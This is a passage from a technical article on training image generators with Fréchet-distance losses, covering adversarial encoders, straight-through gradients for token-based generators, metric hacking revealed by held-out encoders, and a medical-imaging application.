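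Yang and colleagues had deliberately produced a more extreme case by training pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID of 2.09 was better than the original generator's. But its images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and its FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

Gao and colleagues blame the frozen encoders. Each encoder ignores some differences between images, and as long as it doesn't change, the generator pays no penalty for errors of those kinds. Their method, Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD), keeps the frozen encoders and adds one that changes during training. It alternates between two updates:

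- The generator changes its weights to lower the distance in all the feature spaces, including the changing one.
- The changing encoder adjusts its weights to increase the distance between real and generated images, which brings out differences that the generator hasn't fixed yet.

The second update could increase the distance without revealing any new difference, simply by making the encoder's features larger, because the distance grows with their scale. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the changing encoder's features with the mean and covariance of the real images' features, which cancels any such rescaling. Without whitening, training collapsed and the smallest JiT ended with an FID of 10.69.

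The measure of hacking is the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three encoders that neither method used in training. The table compares this with the average over the three encoders in the loss (SigLIP, Inception and MAE), which can be calculated from the reported figures.

| Generator | Trained encoders, FD-loss | Trained encoders, AdvFD | Held-out encoders, FD-loss | Held-out encoders, AdvFD |
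|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 2.61 | 1.81 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 1.02 | 0.82 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.86 | 0.67 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H | 1.09 | 0.98 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

In the trained spaces, the larger generators are about as close to the training set as real photographs are, but in the held-out spaces they are several times further away. AdvFD narrows this gap without closing it, lowering the held-out average by 29% to 41% for JiT and by 7% for pMF-H.

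An extra encoder doesn't help unless it changes during training. When Gao and colleagues added a frozen second Inception network to the loss, the smallest JiT's FID rose from 1.00 to 1.62, whereas the changing version lowered it to 0.79. Giving plain FD-loss as much computing time as AdvFD didn't help either. That result looks more like unstable training than hacking, because the average over the trained encoders rose from 2.6 to 6.8 while the held-out average barely moved.

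The held-out encoders weren't completely independent of the method. Gao and colleagues tried four weights for the changing encoder's part of the loss, and the weight used in their main results had the best held-out average. This probably makes AdvFD look slightly better than it is.

### Generators that choose tokens

Many image generators choose a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, called a codebook, and a decoder turns the tokens into an image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended FD-loss to these generators in *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*.

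Choosing a token blocks the gradient, as choosing a word does in language GANs. Feeding the decoder an average of all codebook entries, weighted by the network's probabilities, would restore the gradient, but the decoder would then receive inputs that never occur when the generator is in use.

A straight-through estimate uses the chosen token to make the image and the blend to compute the gradient. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities and $h$ a list with 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. The decoder receives the codebook entries weighted by

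$$p + \mathrm{sg}(h - p),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The value of this expression is exactly $h$, but its derivative is that of $p$.

Suppose the codebook has two entries, the numbers 0 and 1, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator draws the second. The decoder receives 1, but the gradient calculation uses the blend $0.7 \cdot 0 + 0.3 \cdot 1 = 0.3$, which grows at a rate of 0.21 per unit added to the network's raw score for the second entry. If a larger decoder input would reduce the distance, training raises that score. The gradient estimate is biased because the decoder may respond differently to a switch between entries than to a slight shift in the blend.

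Each token also depends on the ones before it, so Zhang and colleagues run the generator twice per step. It first generates the tokens without computing gradients, then recomputes their probabilities with those same tokens as context. After 3,000 steps, this had lowered the FID of VAR-d16, which builds an image from coarse to fine, from 3.32 to 3.14, whereas using tokens from real images as context, as ordinary training does, had raised it to 43.07. Even with the generator's own tokens as context, the gradient ignores how a different early token would have changed the later ones.

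Zhang and colleagues trained eight generators from four families for 100,000 steps, with only 16 images per step. FID fell by 41.4% on average and FDr⁶ by 52.0%. TiTok-B-64, which represents an image with 64 tokens, reached the best FID, 1.43, down from 2.42. The distances with the three held-out encoders fell for all eight generators. For VAR-d16, the CLIP distance dropped from 104.0 to 46.0.

Training on Inception features alone again lowered FID but left FDr⁶ practically unchanged. For LlamaGen-B, which generates images token by token, FID fell from 5.30 to 3.06 while FDr⁶ stayed at 16.97. The method doesn't require the Fréchet distance. Using an MMD with a bell-shaped kernel instead gave VAR-d16 a slightly better FDr⁶ (5.71 against 6.08) but a worse FID (5.63 against 3.14).

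None of these papers trains a text generator on the distance, and Yang and colleagues mention other kinds of data only as a future hope. Text generators also choose tokens, so a straight-through estimate could in principle carry the gradient. However, text encoders have their own vocabularies, and a blend of the generator's tokens generally has no counterpart in another vocabulary. Token-based image generators avoid this problem because a decoder turns their tokens into pixels, which every image encoder accepts.

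The distance might also be easier to hack with text. A generator trained to reduce the distance computed from GPT-2's last-token vectors could do so mainly by fixing the endings of its texts. Franca and Tong's rankings suggest that gains with one text encoder wouldn't fully carry over to others.

### Reading a score after training on it

A low FID is useful evidence of image quality when researchers have lowered it only indirectly, by building better generators. Once a generator has been trained to minimize FID, a low value mainly shows that the training worked. The means and covariances of Inception's features still nearly match between real and generated images, but this no longer supports the conclusion that the generated images are good.

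Averaging over several encoders helps less than it seems to if the average includes encoders used in the loss. After FD-loss training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, JiT-H, the largest JiT, has an FDr⁶ of 2.65. It appears better than RAE-XL, a multi-step generator that didn't train on the distance and has an FDr⁶ of 3.26. On the three held-out encoders alone, RAE-XL is ahead, with an average of 3.92 to JiT-H's 4.44. A single average also hides the spread in JiT-H's individual ratios, which run from 0.43 for MAE to 10.37 for CLIP.

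One held-out encoder isn't enough either. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, froze the generator and applied the loss to the decoder instead. For VAR-d24, FID fell from 2.11 to 1.24, and the distances with the held-out encoders DINOv2 and CLIP fell too. But the distance with ConvNeXt, also held out, rose by 18%, which a check with only DINOv2 and CLIP would have missed. The ConvNeXt distance rose for five of the eight token-based generators they tested.

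A held-out encoder is most informative when it was trained differently from the encoders in the loss. CLIP and SigLIP were both trained with captions, and training pMF-B with SigLIP in the loss lowered the model's CLIP ratio more than training with any other single encoder. Part of that improvement may come from blind spots the two encoders share. An encoder also stops being fully held out once researchers use its scores to choose settings.

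A check that doesn't use a Fréchet distance avoids these problems. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained generators of liver and brain scans with FD-loss, using a queue of 5,000 images and gradients from 16. They then trained a second network on the synthetic scans to outline tumours and tested it on real patients. The table shows how much the predicted and true tumours overlap for two sets of liver scans, where 100% is a perfect match.

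| Synthetic scans from | LiTS | MCT-LTDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| FD-loss on Inception | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| FD-loss on MedDINOv3 | 52.3% | 64.5% |

MedDINOv3, unlike Inception, learned from abdominal scans. Training on Inception made the synthetic scans less useful than not using FD-loss at all.

The reported gains with MedDINOv3 are probably a little too high, because Marshall and colleagues chose the best of four encoders for each collection using these same results. On brain scans, the best encoder raised the overlap for one tumour region from 65.0% to 66.9%, but rotating, stretching and otherwise altering the real scans gave 68.2%.
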